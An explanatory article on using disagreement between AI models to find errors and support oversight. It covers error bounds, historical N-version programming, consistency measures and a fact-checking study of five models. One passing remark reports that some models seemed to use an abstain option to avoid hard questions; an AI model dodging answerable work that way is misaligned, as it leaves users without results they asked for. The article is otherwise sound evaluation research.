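# Disagreement between AI models as a tool for evaluation and oversight

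## What it proves when two models give different answers

Two AI models disagree when they give different answers to the same question. Researchers use these disagreements to find mistakes, compare models and choose which answers a person should check. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Developers usually measure how often a model is right by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Experts need time to write the key, and they sometimes get entries wrong. Nobody has written a key for much of the work that people now give to models.

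If a question has one right answer and two models give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. An observer can know this without knowing the right answer.

### What follows from two answers

Suppose one model gives 398 as the product of 17 and 24, and another gives 418. The product has only one value, so at least one model is wrong. A reader can conclude this without knowing any arithmetic or how reliable either model has been. But without that information, the reader can't tell which model is wrong. In this case both are, because the product is 408.

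When a question has only two possible answers and two models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. For example, if one model classes 91 as prime and the other classes it as composite, the first is wrong, because 91 is 7 times 13. Refuting either answer establishes the other, whereas refuting one of ten possible answers still leaves nine.

Agreement doesn't allow the same deduction. If both models had answered 398, an observer without a calculator would have noticed nothing wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a formal logic on this asymmetry. Two test-takers who disagree can't both have perfect scores, but two who agree on every answer could have any equal scores, from all correct to all wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel compares checks of this kind to smoke alarms, which can't determine the cause of a fire or put it out.

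Agreement can still be evidence. Accurate models that err on different questions will seldom give the same wrong answer, so a match between them makes the answer more likely to be right. How much more likely depends on how often the two models err together, which the match itself doesn't show. Agreement among more models is still not proof. In the experiments of *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), all seven runs sometimes chose the same option against the answer key. The paper treats this only as a reason to review the key, because models can share a gap in knowledge or misread a question in the same way.

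### Counting the errors of a pair

Two models each answer the same 1,000 questions. Every question has ten options, one of them right, and each model gets 700 questions right. Someone with a complete and correct answer key could sort the questions into four groups:

| Result | Questions | The two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 550 | same |
| Exactly one model right | 300 | different |
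| Both wrong, with different answers | 60 | different |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 90 | same |

The figures are invented, but they resemble real ones. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found that pairs of models scoring above 60% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, disagreed on 16% to 38% of its questions.

The two models give different answers to 300 + 60 = 360 questions. These form the disagreement set, and their share of all questions, 36%, is the disagreement rate. At least one model is wrong on each of them. The other 640 questions form the agreement set, which includes 90 shared errors, questions on which both models give the same wrong answer. Without an answer key, nobody can tell these 90 from the 550 that both models got right.

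At least one model is wrong on 450 questions. A reviewer who checked only the disputed questions would read about a third of the test and find 360 of these, or 80%, but would miss the 90 where both models give the same wrong answer. In this example, an answer is also more likely to be right when the models agree. Answers that both models give are right 550 times in 640, or 86% of the time, compared with 70% for either model alone, though about one in seven is still wrong.

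A short formula connects these numbers. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two models' error rates, both 0.30 here. Let B be the share of all questions that both models get wrong, which is 150 in 1,000, or 0.15. Let s be the share of those questions on which they give the same wrong answer, which is 90/150, or 0.6.

The sum e₁ + e₂ counts a question once if one model gets it wrong and twice if both do. The disagreement rate needs a different count where both models are wrong: one if their wrong answers differ, zero if they match. Subtracting B brings every question that both get wrong down from two to one. Subtracting a further B × s brings those with matching answers down to zero. The result is an identity, true of any pair of models on any set of questions with one right answer each:

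disagreement rate = e₁ + e₂ − B(1 + s)

The formula gives 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.15 × 1.6 = 0.36 for the example, which matches the table. With two options there is only one wrong answer, so s is always 1 and the last term becomes 2B.

An observer without an answer key sees only the left-hand side of the equation, the disagreement rate. A rate of 36% fits the pair in the example, but it also fits two models at 82% accuracy that never miss the same question, and two models at 50% accuracy that miss 400 questions together and give the same wrong answer on 240 of them. The disagreement rate alone cannot distinguish these pairs, but it does exclude some possibilities. Because B(1 + s) is never negative, the disagreement rate cannot exceed e₁ + e₂, so the average error rate of the two models is at least half their disagreement rate.

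In the example this floor is 18%, while the true average is 30%. The difference comes entirely from the questions that both models get wrong, so the floor equals the true average only when there are no such questions. Even so, someone who knows nothing about the subject and sees only that two models differ on 360 questions out of 1,000 can be certain that at least one of them scores 82% or lower.

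The same inequality limits how often two models can disagree, given their claimed accuracies. If each is 95% accurate, their error rates add up to 10%, so they can disagree on at most 10% of the questions. If they disagree on 14%, their average accuracy is at most 93%, so at least one of the claimed scores is too high. Jiang and Baek (2022) state in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* that two neural networks with the same error rate can disagree on a share of inputs anywhere from zero to twice that rate.

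When two models differ in accuracy, their disagreement rate is at least the gap between their error rates, because the weaker model must miss some questions that the stronger one gets right, and their answers differ on those. A model with 95% accuracy and one with 80% accuracy will disagree on between 15% and 25% of questions.

Disagreement sets no comparable upper limit on error. Two models that make exactly the same mistakes never disagree, whatever their accuracy. Knowing how accurate each model is also doesn't determine how many errors a comparison will catch. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) show this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* for two models that judge whether claims are true or false. The rate at which both accept the same false claim can be anything up to the error rate of the better model. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models would accept 0.5%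 of false claims if their mistakes were independent, and 5% in the worst case.

Gorbett and colleagues define the coverage of a comparison as the share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes by disagreeing. It equals one minus the ratio of the shared error rate to the better model's error rate. For the two error rates just given, coverage is 90% if the mistakes are independent and zero in the worst case, even though neither model's score changes. In the running example, each model makes 300 errors and the other repeats 90 of them, so coverage is 70%. This is lower than the 80% above because it counts only one model's errors, not every question that at least one model got wrong.

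### When different answers do not mean an error

When two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, provided that the question has one right answer, both models received the same question, and their answers can be compared. If any of these conditions fails, the models can differ without either being wrong.

The bound above may not apply to matters of taste, such as which of two chatbot replies is better. In MT-Bench, human or AI judges compare two replies to a question and choose the better one or declare a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that human experts agree on about 80% of these comparisons. If each comparison had one right verdict, the bound would apply to the experts as it does to models, and their average error rate would be at least 10%. If the choice is partly a matter of preference, some of the remaining 20% contains no error at all. Logic alone cannot show which reading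 is correct, because it cannot establish that a right answer exists. Nor does 80% agreement by itself show whether an answer key built from the experts' votes is good enough. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes that researchers who build such a key should report how accurate the experts could be, given their disagreements, on the assumption that a right answer exists.

An ambiguous question causes the same problem but is harder to notice. If two models are asked for the capital of Georgia, one may answer Tbilisi and the other Atlanta, and both are correct, one for the country and the other for the US state. Professionally written tests also contain ambiguous questions. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* reports hand checks of three questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. One had independent support for the view that its answer key was wrong, one was ambiguous, and one listed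 the same wrong option twice. On that last question, two models could choose different letters and still give the same answer.

A question with no right answer among its options is less of a problem. Every option is wrong, so a disagreement still involves an error. Disagreement proves that at least one model is wrong as long as two different answers cannot both be right.

Tasks with many acceptable results routinely break this condition, and software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes a system at the computer maker DIGITAL that fed randomly generated C programs to several compilers, the tools that turn source code into something a machine can run, and compared the results. The C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two compilers can produce different results and both comply. DIGITAL's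 engineers therefore regenerated each suspicious program with extra checks inside it, and discarded the test if the new version broke the standard's rules when it ran. They also printed only a few significant digits so that rounding differences would not count as disagreements.

Comparisons of written answers need similar care. A strict comparison will count "0.5" and "one half" as a disagreement, while a loose one may count 0.5 and 0.6 as a match and miss a real error.

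The requirement that both models answer the same question is easy to break by accident, for instance when one model receives a newer version of a document than the other. It is also stricter than it needs to be, because answers to different questions still show that at least one model is wrong if they cannot both be true. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues work with classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, whose tasks differ but whose answers constrain one another. If one classifier labels an animal a cat and another labels the same animal a dog, at least one is wrong, even though they were asked different questions.

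When engineers cannot guarantee these conditions, a disagreement no longer proves that an answer is wrong, but it can still be worth checking. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, a task on which two different translations may both be valid. Their checks had accepted a wrong translation, and they discovered the error only because a second model, which they were trying out to save money, disagreed with the first on that piece of code. They treat a disagreement as a reason to verify the code, and regard agreement as weak evidence that it is correct because models share training data and default habits.

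### The idea before language models

Builders of safety-critical software were relying on disagreement by the 1980s. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, separate teams write the same program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a vote among their outputs decides the result. Some systems used two versions and no vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs computed the settings for the wing slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected after a short delay and backup procedures took over. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. In both systems, a disagreement showed that one of the programs was at fault, and the system could respond without determining which.

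Some advocates went further and proposed a low-effort way to test software by running two versions on a huge number of inputs and accepting the output wherever they match. This is safe only if separate programmers rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

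Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which causes errors at limited precision. Others had forgotten, when checking whether three points lie on a line, that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every case where the second did.

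Knight and Leveson showed that B in the identity was far larger than independence would predict, but they did not measure s. Each program produced 241 results per case, and a single wrong one counted as a failure, so two programs could fail on the same case with different results, which a comparison would have caught. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Cost did more to confine the method to specialised uses, since N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun to experiment with many versions again.

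In McKeeman's compiler tests, a difference between compilers was only a possible bug, and an engineer then had to examine it. The method exposed new bugs every day that DIGITAL used it. Most were in the other compilers, which DIGITAL had included only for comparison.

Machine learning researchers turned to disagreement for a different reason, to reduce the number of labelled examples a learner needs by choosing which inputs to have labelled. In 1992, *Query by Committee*, by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, trained a committee of learners on the same examples, then looked for an input on which half answered yes and half no. Exactly half the committee must be wrong about such an input, and its correct label shows which half.

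In *Co-Validation*, Madani, Pennock and Flake used the rate at which two independently trained classifiers differ on unlabelled data to estimate errors and to choose between models. Without further assumptions, this rate gives only a lower limit on error. In 2001, *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, by Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, showed how one assumption can also give an upper limit. In co-training, two classifiers learn to label the same items from different information. For example, to decide whether a name in a text refers to a person, an organisation or a place, one might see only the name and the other only the surrounding words. Dasgupta and colleagues assumed that the name and its surroundings are statistically independent once the true label is fixed. Under that assumption, two classifiers that agree on most of a large unlabelled sample must both have low error rates,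 and their disagreement rate is an approximate upper limit on those error rates.

The theorem guarantees accuracy only up to a consistent renaming of the labels. Two classifiers that both call every person an organisation and every organisation a person agree perfectly, and no amount of unlabelled text can reveal the error. A few labelled examples are needed to determine which names are right. The theorem also relies on the independence assumption, which Dasgupta and colleagues described as "at best only approximately true in practice".

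## Choosing the models, the questions and the form of the answers

Two researchers can compare the same two models and get very different disagreement rates, because the rate depends on which questions they ask, how they word them, which answers they allow and what they count as a match. A poor choice can create disagreements that reflect the test more than the models.

### Which models and which questions

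The best pair of models depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone looking for errors in one model needs a second model that is about as accurate but makes different mistakes, which usually means one from another developer. Someone who wants to know what an update changed would compare two versions of the same model.

Comparing a strong model with a much weaker one is of little use for finding the strong model's errors. Suppose one model is 95% accurate and the other 60%. They must disagree on at least 35% of questions, but the stronger model is right in at least seven of every eight disagreements, so a reviewer would spend most of the time confirming that the weaker model was wrong.

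A near-copy has the opposite fault, because it repeats the errors it should expose. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested 24 fairly small models on 500 multiple-choice questions. After adjusting for overall skill, it found the strongest tendency to be right and wrong on the same questions in two pairs of successive releases: Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

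The questions should resemble the work that the models will do. Public benchmarks are convenient, but their questions and answers may be in the models' training data. Two models that have memorised a published answer will agree even if neither could have worked it out. If researchers choose questions because models have failed on them, they will find more disagreement than they would in ordinary use.

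The number of questions limits the precision of the rate. For the pair in the running example, with 360 disputes in 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With 100 questions it would be about 9. Both figures assume that the questions are unrelated. Fifty questions about one news event would give a less precise rate than fifty about separate subjects.

### Options, free text and "cannot tell"

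Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to compare, because two answers match only if they are the same option. But a model that can't work out the answer still has to pick an option, so some matches are luck. Two models that pick at random will agree on about a quarter of four-option questions and a tenth of ten-option ones.

Allowing "cannot tell" as an answer separates doubt from judgement but makes disagreement harder to count. A model that answers "false" and one that answers "cannot tell" don't contradict each other. Suppose that in the running example one model declines 100 questions, 70 of them from the disagreement set. The pair now disagrees on 290 of the 900 questions that both answer, or 32%, although neither model's knowledge has improved. A fair report gives this rate together with how often each model declined, since a model that declines every hard question will seldom disagree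 with another model.

With free text, someone has to decide when two answers mean the same thing and how much a complete answer should contain. In *Doc2CI*, Ghaleb (2026) found that most of the largest gaps between models came from the length of the answer. He asked 16 models to write configuration files for continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of software after each change. The requests came from the official documentation of four services, and a program scored each file by its similarity to the example printed there. On 852 requests, one model scored high and another very low. Ghaleb examined the outputs by hand for a random sample of 86 of these requests.

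Only 18 of the 86 gaps came from a real failure, such as a placeholder or an essay in place of a file. The other 68 (79%) came from the benchmark or from how complete the output was. In 51 of these, the models had written different amounts. Typically one reproduced the short fragment in the documentation while others built a complete file around it. For one request, the documentation's example was the single line "permissions: {}". GPT-4o reproduced that line and scored close to 1, while two CodeLlama models put it inside a complete, valid file and scored close to 0. In another 15 cases the documentation's example was not a configuration file of the right kind, and in the last 2 more than one answer was valid.

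The 79% applies to extreme gaps in similarity to a reference, and the share would probably be lower among disagreements in general. The prompt also contributed, because the models had to produce a file that was both minimal and valid. A bare fragment is often invalid on its own, so equally able models could resolve the conflict differently. Some labels were doubtful, but Ghaleb calculates that even if every doubtful case were a real failure, real failures would make up at most 37% of the sample.

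A program has to find the answers in the models' replies before it can compare them. Ali's program could not find one clear answer in 1.3% of 48,000 replies. Because each question had 96 replies, even this small share left 217 of the 500 questions with at least one such reply.

A length limit can distort the results more. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, Ali allowed one model 256 tokens, or word fragments, for each solution. More than half of its replies were cut off, and its accuracy was 51%, compared with 90% when the limit was 1,024 tokens. A second model that solved 90% of the problems within the shorter limit would have disagreed with the first on at least 39% of them, mostly because of the cut-off. Testers can avoid this by rerunning truncated and unreadable replies, or by excluding them and reporting how many there were.

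### How often a model disagrees with itself

A model may also give different answers when someone repeats or rewords a question, and how often this happens is called self-disagreement. Conflicting answers from one model prove that at least one answer is wrong, just as conflicting answers from two models do. Self-disagreement also provides a baseline for comparing two models, because some of the disagreement between them would have appeared between two runs of either one.

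To measure the baseline, a tester runs each model twice on the same questions. In the running example, suppose one model changes its answer on 6% of questions between runs and the other on 10%. The baseline is their average, 8%, and the pair's disagreement rate of 36% is 28 percentage points higher.

A short derivation shows why the average is the right amount to subtract. On a given question, let pᵢ be the chance that model P gives answer i, and qᵢ the chance that model Q gives it. Two independent runs of P differ with probability 1 − Σpᵢ², and two runs of Q with probability 1 − Σqᵢ². One run of P and one of Q differ with probability 1 − Σpᵢqᵢ. Subtracting the average self-disagreement of P and Q from their disagreement with each other leaves

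excess disagreement = ½ Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The excess is zero when both models give each answer with the same frequency, and it grows as their frequencies diverge. It is an average over questions, so an excess of 28 points doesn't mean that exactly 280 disputes would recur in another run. The baseline also doesn't weaken the proof of error on the 360 disputed questions, even if one of the models would have answered differently in another run.

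Repeating a question word for word measures only the randomness in how a model produces its answer. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called deterministic decoding. Ali collected all 48,000 answers twice this way, and only 6 of the chosen options changed.

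Deterministic decoding doesn't remove sensitivity to wording. A reworded question is a different input, so the model calculates different probabilities, and if two answers were almost equally probable, the top answer can change. The two most probable letters were nearly tied in 5% of Ali's cases. Deterministic decoding also hides uncertainty, because a model that favours an answer by 51 to 49 will repeat it as consistently as one that favours it by 99 to 1.

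A full baseline requires repeating the question in the same words, in new words with the same meaning, and with the options in a different order. When the order changes, the tester should compare the content of the chosen options and ignore their letters.

Reordering the answer options can expose a preference for certain letters. In Ali's tests, Llama-3.2-1B answered A 81% of the time when the options were in their original order. It was accurate when A was correct but did worse than random guessing when any other letter was. Without reordering, such a model seems to know only the material in questions whose answer is A. Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, was about equally accurate at every letter.

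One model's strong preference for an answer letter can distort the results for a whole group of models. Ali looked for sets of questions that the 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. A researcher might attribute such sets to a shared gap in knowledge, but the largest pattern beyond general skill depended on the letter of the right answer. When the right answer to a question moved from B to C, the models' results on it became similar to their results on questions whose answer had already been C, and bore little resemblance to their earlier results on the same question. Most of this pattern's excess over chance disappeared when Ali removed Llama-3.2-1B, although a weaker pattern remained.

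Ali's remedy is to rotate the four options through every position and count a question as correct only if the model gets it right each time. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference passes this test on at most one question in 256. Options that refer to other options, such as "both A and B", need care because rotation can change their meaning. Ali found them in 23 of the 500 questions.

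Random seeds can create false patterns too. A seed is the number that starts a computer's sequence of random draws. If a tester uses one seed for every question in a run, each question receives the same draws, so a draw that favours B favours it throughout the test. Ali found no sign of linked answers in twelve runs of single models with a separate seed for each answer. Links appeared in a run with a shared seed, and in two runs that put the same worked examples before every question. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters from those examples. The effect of the shared seed did not show in the total score, because gains on questions with one answer letter cancelled losses on others.

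The strongest models of 2026 are not fully consistent, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The top five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but they were right across repeated runs and all the variants for only 80.5% to 92.4% of families.

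These figures don't measure how often a model disagrees with itself, because a change of objects can change the right answer, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also counts as failing. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so their results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

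Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a longer test of public chatbots. The British fact-checking charity asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff annotated the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. They expected a consistent chatbot to give materially the same answer over time and across different wordings. They found a handful of clear failures, including a chatbot that abandoned a coherent answer. But over ten weeks the facts may change, and a company may replace the model behind its chatbot. Two runs on the same day make it easier to separate instability from a justified change.

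Information about the user is also part of the input. For their ConsistencyAI benchmark, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked each of 19 models for five facts on a topic and repeated the request 100 times for users with different backgrounds. Anyone comparing two models should therefore describe the same user to both.

A single answer per question is enough to calculate a disagreement rate, and a second run of each model gives the average baseline. Judging a particular question takes more samples. If a model gives its less common answer one time in ten, five runs will miss that answer 59% of the time. More runs can't expose an error that the model makes every time, so a second model is still useful. In an additional analysis, Ali found that agreement with two large models identified the errors of Qwen2.5-7B better than 100 of its own samples did.

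### Five models judge a thousand claims

A study by Lenz, which runs a fact-checking platform, shows how much these choices matter. In the first version, from May 2026, Jordanov took 1,000 claims that users had submitted to the platform and asked five systems to label each one True, Mostly True, Misleading or False, without explaining their answers. Two of the systems were the same Gemini model with and without web search. The five systems gave differing labels to 67% of the claims. For 21% of the claims, at least one system answered True and another answered False.

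Readers objected that the prompt did not define the four labels. A claim can be both true and misleading, so two models could assess the facts the same way and choose different labels. One claim was that incomplete forms are among the most common reasons for rejecting Egyptian visa applications. The models split between True and Mostly True, which mean almost the same thing for such a vague claim.

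Readers also criticised the lack of a "cannot verify" option. Three of the five systems had no web search, yet the test included recent events, such as a reported drone attack on Moscow on 18 May 2026. A model without access to the news had no sound basis for choosing any of the four labels. Other readers asked for a comparison with human fact-checkers, who also disagree with one another.

Jordanov replied that early trials had included an option to abstain, and that some models seemed to use it to avoid hard questions. He also pointed out that the two systems with web search gave different verdicts on 42% of the claims. A lack of access to the news can't explain those differences, though vague labels could still explain them.

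The revised study, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), addressed several of these complaints. It replaced Misleading with Mixed and Mostly False, for a five-point scale, and briefly defined each label. The models had web search and wrote a few sentences of reasoning before their verdict. Lenz also used new models and new claims. It again left out the option to abstain, arguing that a refusal is not comparable with a confident wrong verdict and gives the user no result. Models could instead express doubt through a confidence score from 1 to 10.

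All five models returned a usable verdict on 997 claims, and they split on 63% of them. The two versions differ in so many ways that nobody can attribute the fall from 67% to any one improvement, and *Beyond Benchmarks* warns against comparing their numbers. Individual pairs of models disagreed on between 24% and 51% of the claims, with an average of about 37%. The rate for the whole panel is higher because the panel splits whenever any one model differs, so adding models can raise this figure but not lower it.

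Many of the splits were small. On 400 claims, the models' verdicts differed by only one category, such as True and Mostly True. On 232 claims, or 23%, they differed by at least two categories, and on 34 of these at least one model answered True and another False. If every claim has exactly one right verdict, these counts imply that the five models were wrong at least 23% of the time on average. That assumption is doubtful for claims that could reasonably fall into either of two neighbouring categories.

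*Beyond Benchmarks* also reports Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares the disagreement among raters with what would appear if someone shuffled their verdicts among the claims at random:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two models differ on 10% of claims. If each answers True half the time and False the other half, chance would produce 50% disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. If each answers True 80% of the time, chance would produce 32% disagreement, so alpha is 0.69. The ordinal version of alpha is suited to scales with ordered categories because it counts True against False as a larger disagreement than True against Mostly True.

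The five models' verdicts had an ordinal alpha of 0.77. Krippendorff recommends relying on judgements only when alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80. Like any measure of agreement, alpha does not show whether the verdicts were right.

The confidence scores partly substituted for an option to abstain. The models' verdicts were two or more categories apart on 3% of the claims where all five gave a score of 9 or 10, and on 54% of the claims where at least one gave a score of 6 or lower. But the same score meant different things for different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave itself 10 out of 10 on 69% of claims, while Claude Fable 5 did so on 18%.

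Some of the disputes concern plain facts. Given the claim that the US Senate had approved a resolution halting hostilities against Iran, two models answered True, two Mostly False and one False. A person could settle this from the Senate's records for the date in the prompt. Other disputes depend on definitions. The five models gave four different verdicts on whether chickens existed before chicken eggs, which depends on what counts as a chicken egg.

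Lenz ran each claim only once per model, so the study doesn't measure how often a model disagrees with itself, and some of the disagreements between models might disappear on a second run. Claude Fable 5 failed to return a usable verdict on 145 claims. Lenz sent these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but recorded the results under Fable 5, so about one in seven of the verdicts listed for Fable 5 came from Opus 4.8. In 39 of the 5,000 runs, a model cited Lenz's website, and 10 of those citations were to Lenz's verdict on the claim the model was judging.

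Lenz has an interest in the result, because evidence that single models are unreliable fact-checkers supports the case for a dedicated service. It has published the claims, verdicts and code, so others can repeat the test. It has no human verdicts on the claims yet, and human fact-checkers working on a similar collection also agreed only moderately.

### Telling a real disagreement from an artefact

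When two models give different answers, a reviewer can go through these checks before looking for the right one:

1. Compare the inputs. Both models need the same question, date, documents and instructions, and the same access to the web.
2. Read both replies in full. Set aside refusals and replies that broke off early, and correct any answer that the software extracted wrongly.
3. Ask whether both answers could be true. They may differ only in length or format, or the question may allow more than one reading.
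4. Check the permitted answers. If the labels overlap, or if "cannot tell" was the only reasonable reply and the prompt did not allow it, the fault lies in the test.
5. Put the question to each model again in the same words, with a new seed. If a model changes its answer, record this as self-disagreement, which is still evidence of an error.
6. Reword the question, then move the options. If a model keeps choosing the same letter while the content behind it changes, discard its answer.
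7. If both models keep to their conflicting answers, treat the disagreement as real and look for outside evidence about which answer is right.

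## Measuring disagreement across benchmarks and model pairs

The same disagreement rate can come from similar models or very different ones, so researchers have devised measures that also account for accuracy and for whether models give the same wrong answers. These measures don't always rank pairs of models in the same order.

### Scoring one pair in several ways

The disagreement rate, 0.36 in the running example, is the share of answers that would change if one model replaced the other, and it can be computed without an answer key. It is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by both being right. Two weak models may differ on most questions simply because both are often wrong.

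Error consistency corrects for accuracy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced it in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image-recognition programs with those of people. It uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Let c_exp be the share one would expect from two models with the same accuracies, a₁ and a₂, whose mistakes were independent:

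c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

In the running example, both models are right on 550 questions and both are wrong on 150, so c_obs is 0.70. If their errors were independent, the expected value would be 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Error consistency is therefore 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29. A value of 0 means that the mistakes overlap as much as expected by chance, and 1 means that the models fail on exactly the same questions.

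Many papers report the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between errors instead, written ρ. Gorbett and colleagues use it to split the share of questions that both models get wrong, B, into a part due to the error rates and a part due to error correlation:

B = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

For the running example, this is 0.09 + 0.286 × 0.21 = 0.15. Error consistency equals ρ when two models are equally accurate, and is closer to zero than ρ when their accuracies differ.

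Both measures ignore which wrong answer a model gives. If the two models in the example gave different answers on all 150 questions that both miss, they would disagree on 45% of the test. If their wrong answers always matched, they would disagree on 30%. Error consistency is 0.29 in both cases. It works well for checking whether two models miss the same questions, and it loses no information on questions with two options, since only one of them is wrong.

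Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, which treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. In its simplest form, called one-hot, each model counts as fully certain of the option it chose. Then c_obs is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, and for questions with k options

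c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (k − 1)

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

Dividing by k − 1 assumes that a model that errs picks among the wrong options at random. In the running example, c_obs is 0.64 and c_exp is 0.49 + 0.09/9 = 0.50, so CAPA is 0.14/0.50 = 0.28. It would be 0.10 if the models never gave the same wrong answer on the questions they both failed, and 0.40 if they always did. With two options, one-hot CAPA equals error consistency. For free-text answers, where two models are unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance, Goel and colleagues drop the last term of c_exp, which would give 0.29 here.

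One-hot CAPA can also be written as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from independent models, here 1 − 0.36/0.50. Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but it calculates expected disagreement from how often raters use each label. That makes little sense for multiple-choice tests, where the letter B means something different in every question. CAPA calculates it from the models' accuracies, so it requires an answer key.

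The full version of CAPA replaces the chosen option with the probabilities that a model assigns to all the options. For each question, c_obs adds up the products of the two models' probabilities for each option, and the average probability of the right option replaces accuracy. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions of two options each. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two questions, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is right only on the first question, so both models get the first question right and the second wrong, and error consistency is 1. Full CAPA is only 0.21, because the models' confidence is limited and differs between them.

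This sensitivity can make an uncertain model look unlike an exact copy of itself. If a model gives the right one of two options a probability of 0.6 on every question, comparing it with its copy gives 0.52 for both c_obs and c_exp, so CAPA is zero. This happens because the formula treats the two sets of answers as separate random draws, which can differ even when the probabilities are identical. Developers of closed models also often withhold the probabilities needed for this calculation. The one-hot version avoids both problems but can't distinguish a near-tie from a firm choice.

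*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This is s in the formula for the disagreement rate. It is 0.60 in the running example, while models that picked wrong options at random would match on one in nine. It is the natural measure for finding out whether a joint failure will show up as a disagreement, but it leaves out how common joint failures are. A pair that misses only 10 questions together and gives matching answers on 6 of them also scores 0.60. The estimate is also less precise when there are few joint failures. The 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 150 joint failures and 21 with 20.

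Wrong options are seldom equally plausible. A question may have one plausible wrong option and eight absurd ones, and two unrelated models will often both choose the plausible one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore estimate chance agreement from other models. They take the questions that at least one of the pair gets wrong and measure the share on which both give the same wrong answer. In the running example this is 90/450, or 0.20. They then estimate the share expected under independence, using how often the wrong answers of all the other models match on the same questions.

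If those other models' wrong answers matched 40% of the time, independence would give 0.07, and the chance-corrected score would be (0.20 − 0.07)/(1 − 0.07), or 0.14. If models instead chose at random among nine wrong options, the score would be 0.18. So about a quarter of the apparent excess would come from wrong options that many models choose. A drawback of this correction is that a pair's score depends on which other models the researchers included.

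| Measure | Running example | If errors were independent | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 0.36 | 0.50 | Counting disputes, or answers that a change of model would alter |
| Error consistency | 0.29 | 0 | Seeing whether models fail on the same questions |
| One-hot CAPA | 0.28 | 0 | Comparing the similarity of pairs with different accuracies |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0.60 | 0.11 | Judging whether a joint failure will appear as a dispute |

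None of these numbers alone measures how useful one model is for checking another. If a model with 70% accuracy repeats every error of a model with 95% accuracy, with the same wrong answers, it exposes none of the stronger model's errors. Yet CAPA is only 0.25, slightly lower than in the running example, where each model exposes 70% of the other's errors. CAPA is low here because the weaker model's many extra errors make the pair look dissimilar.

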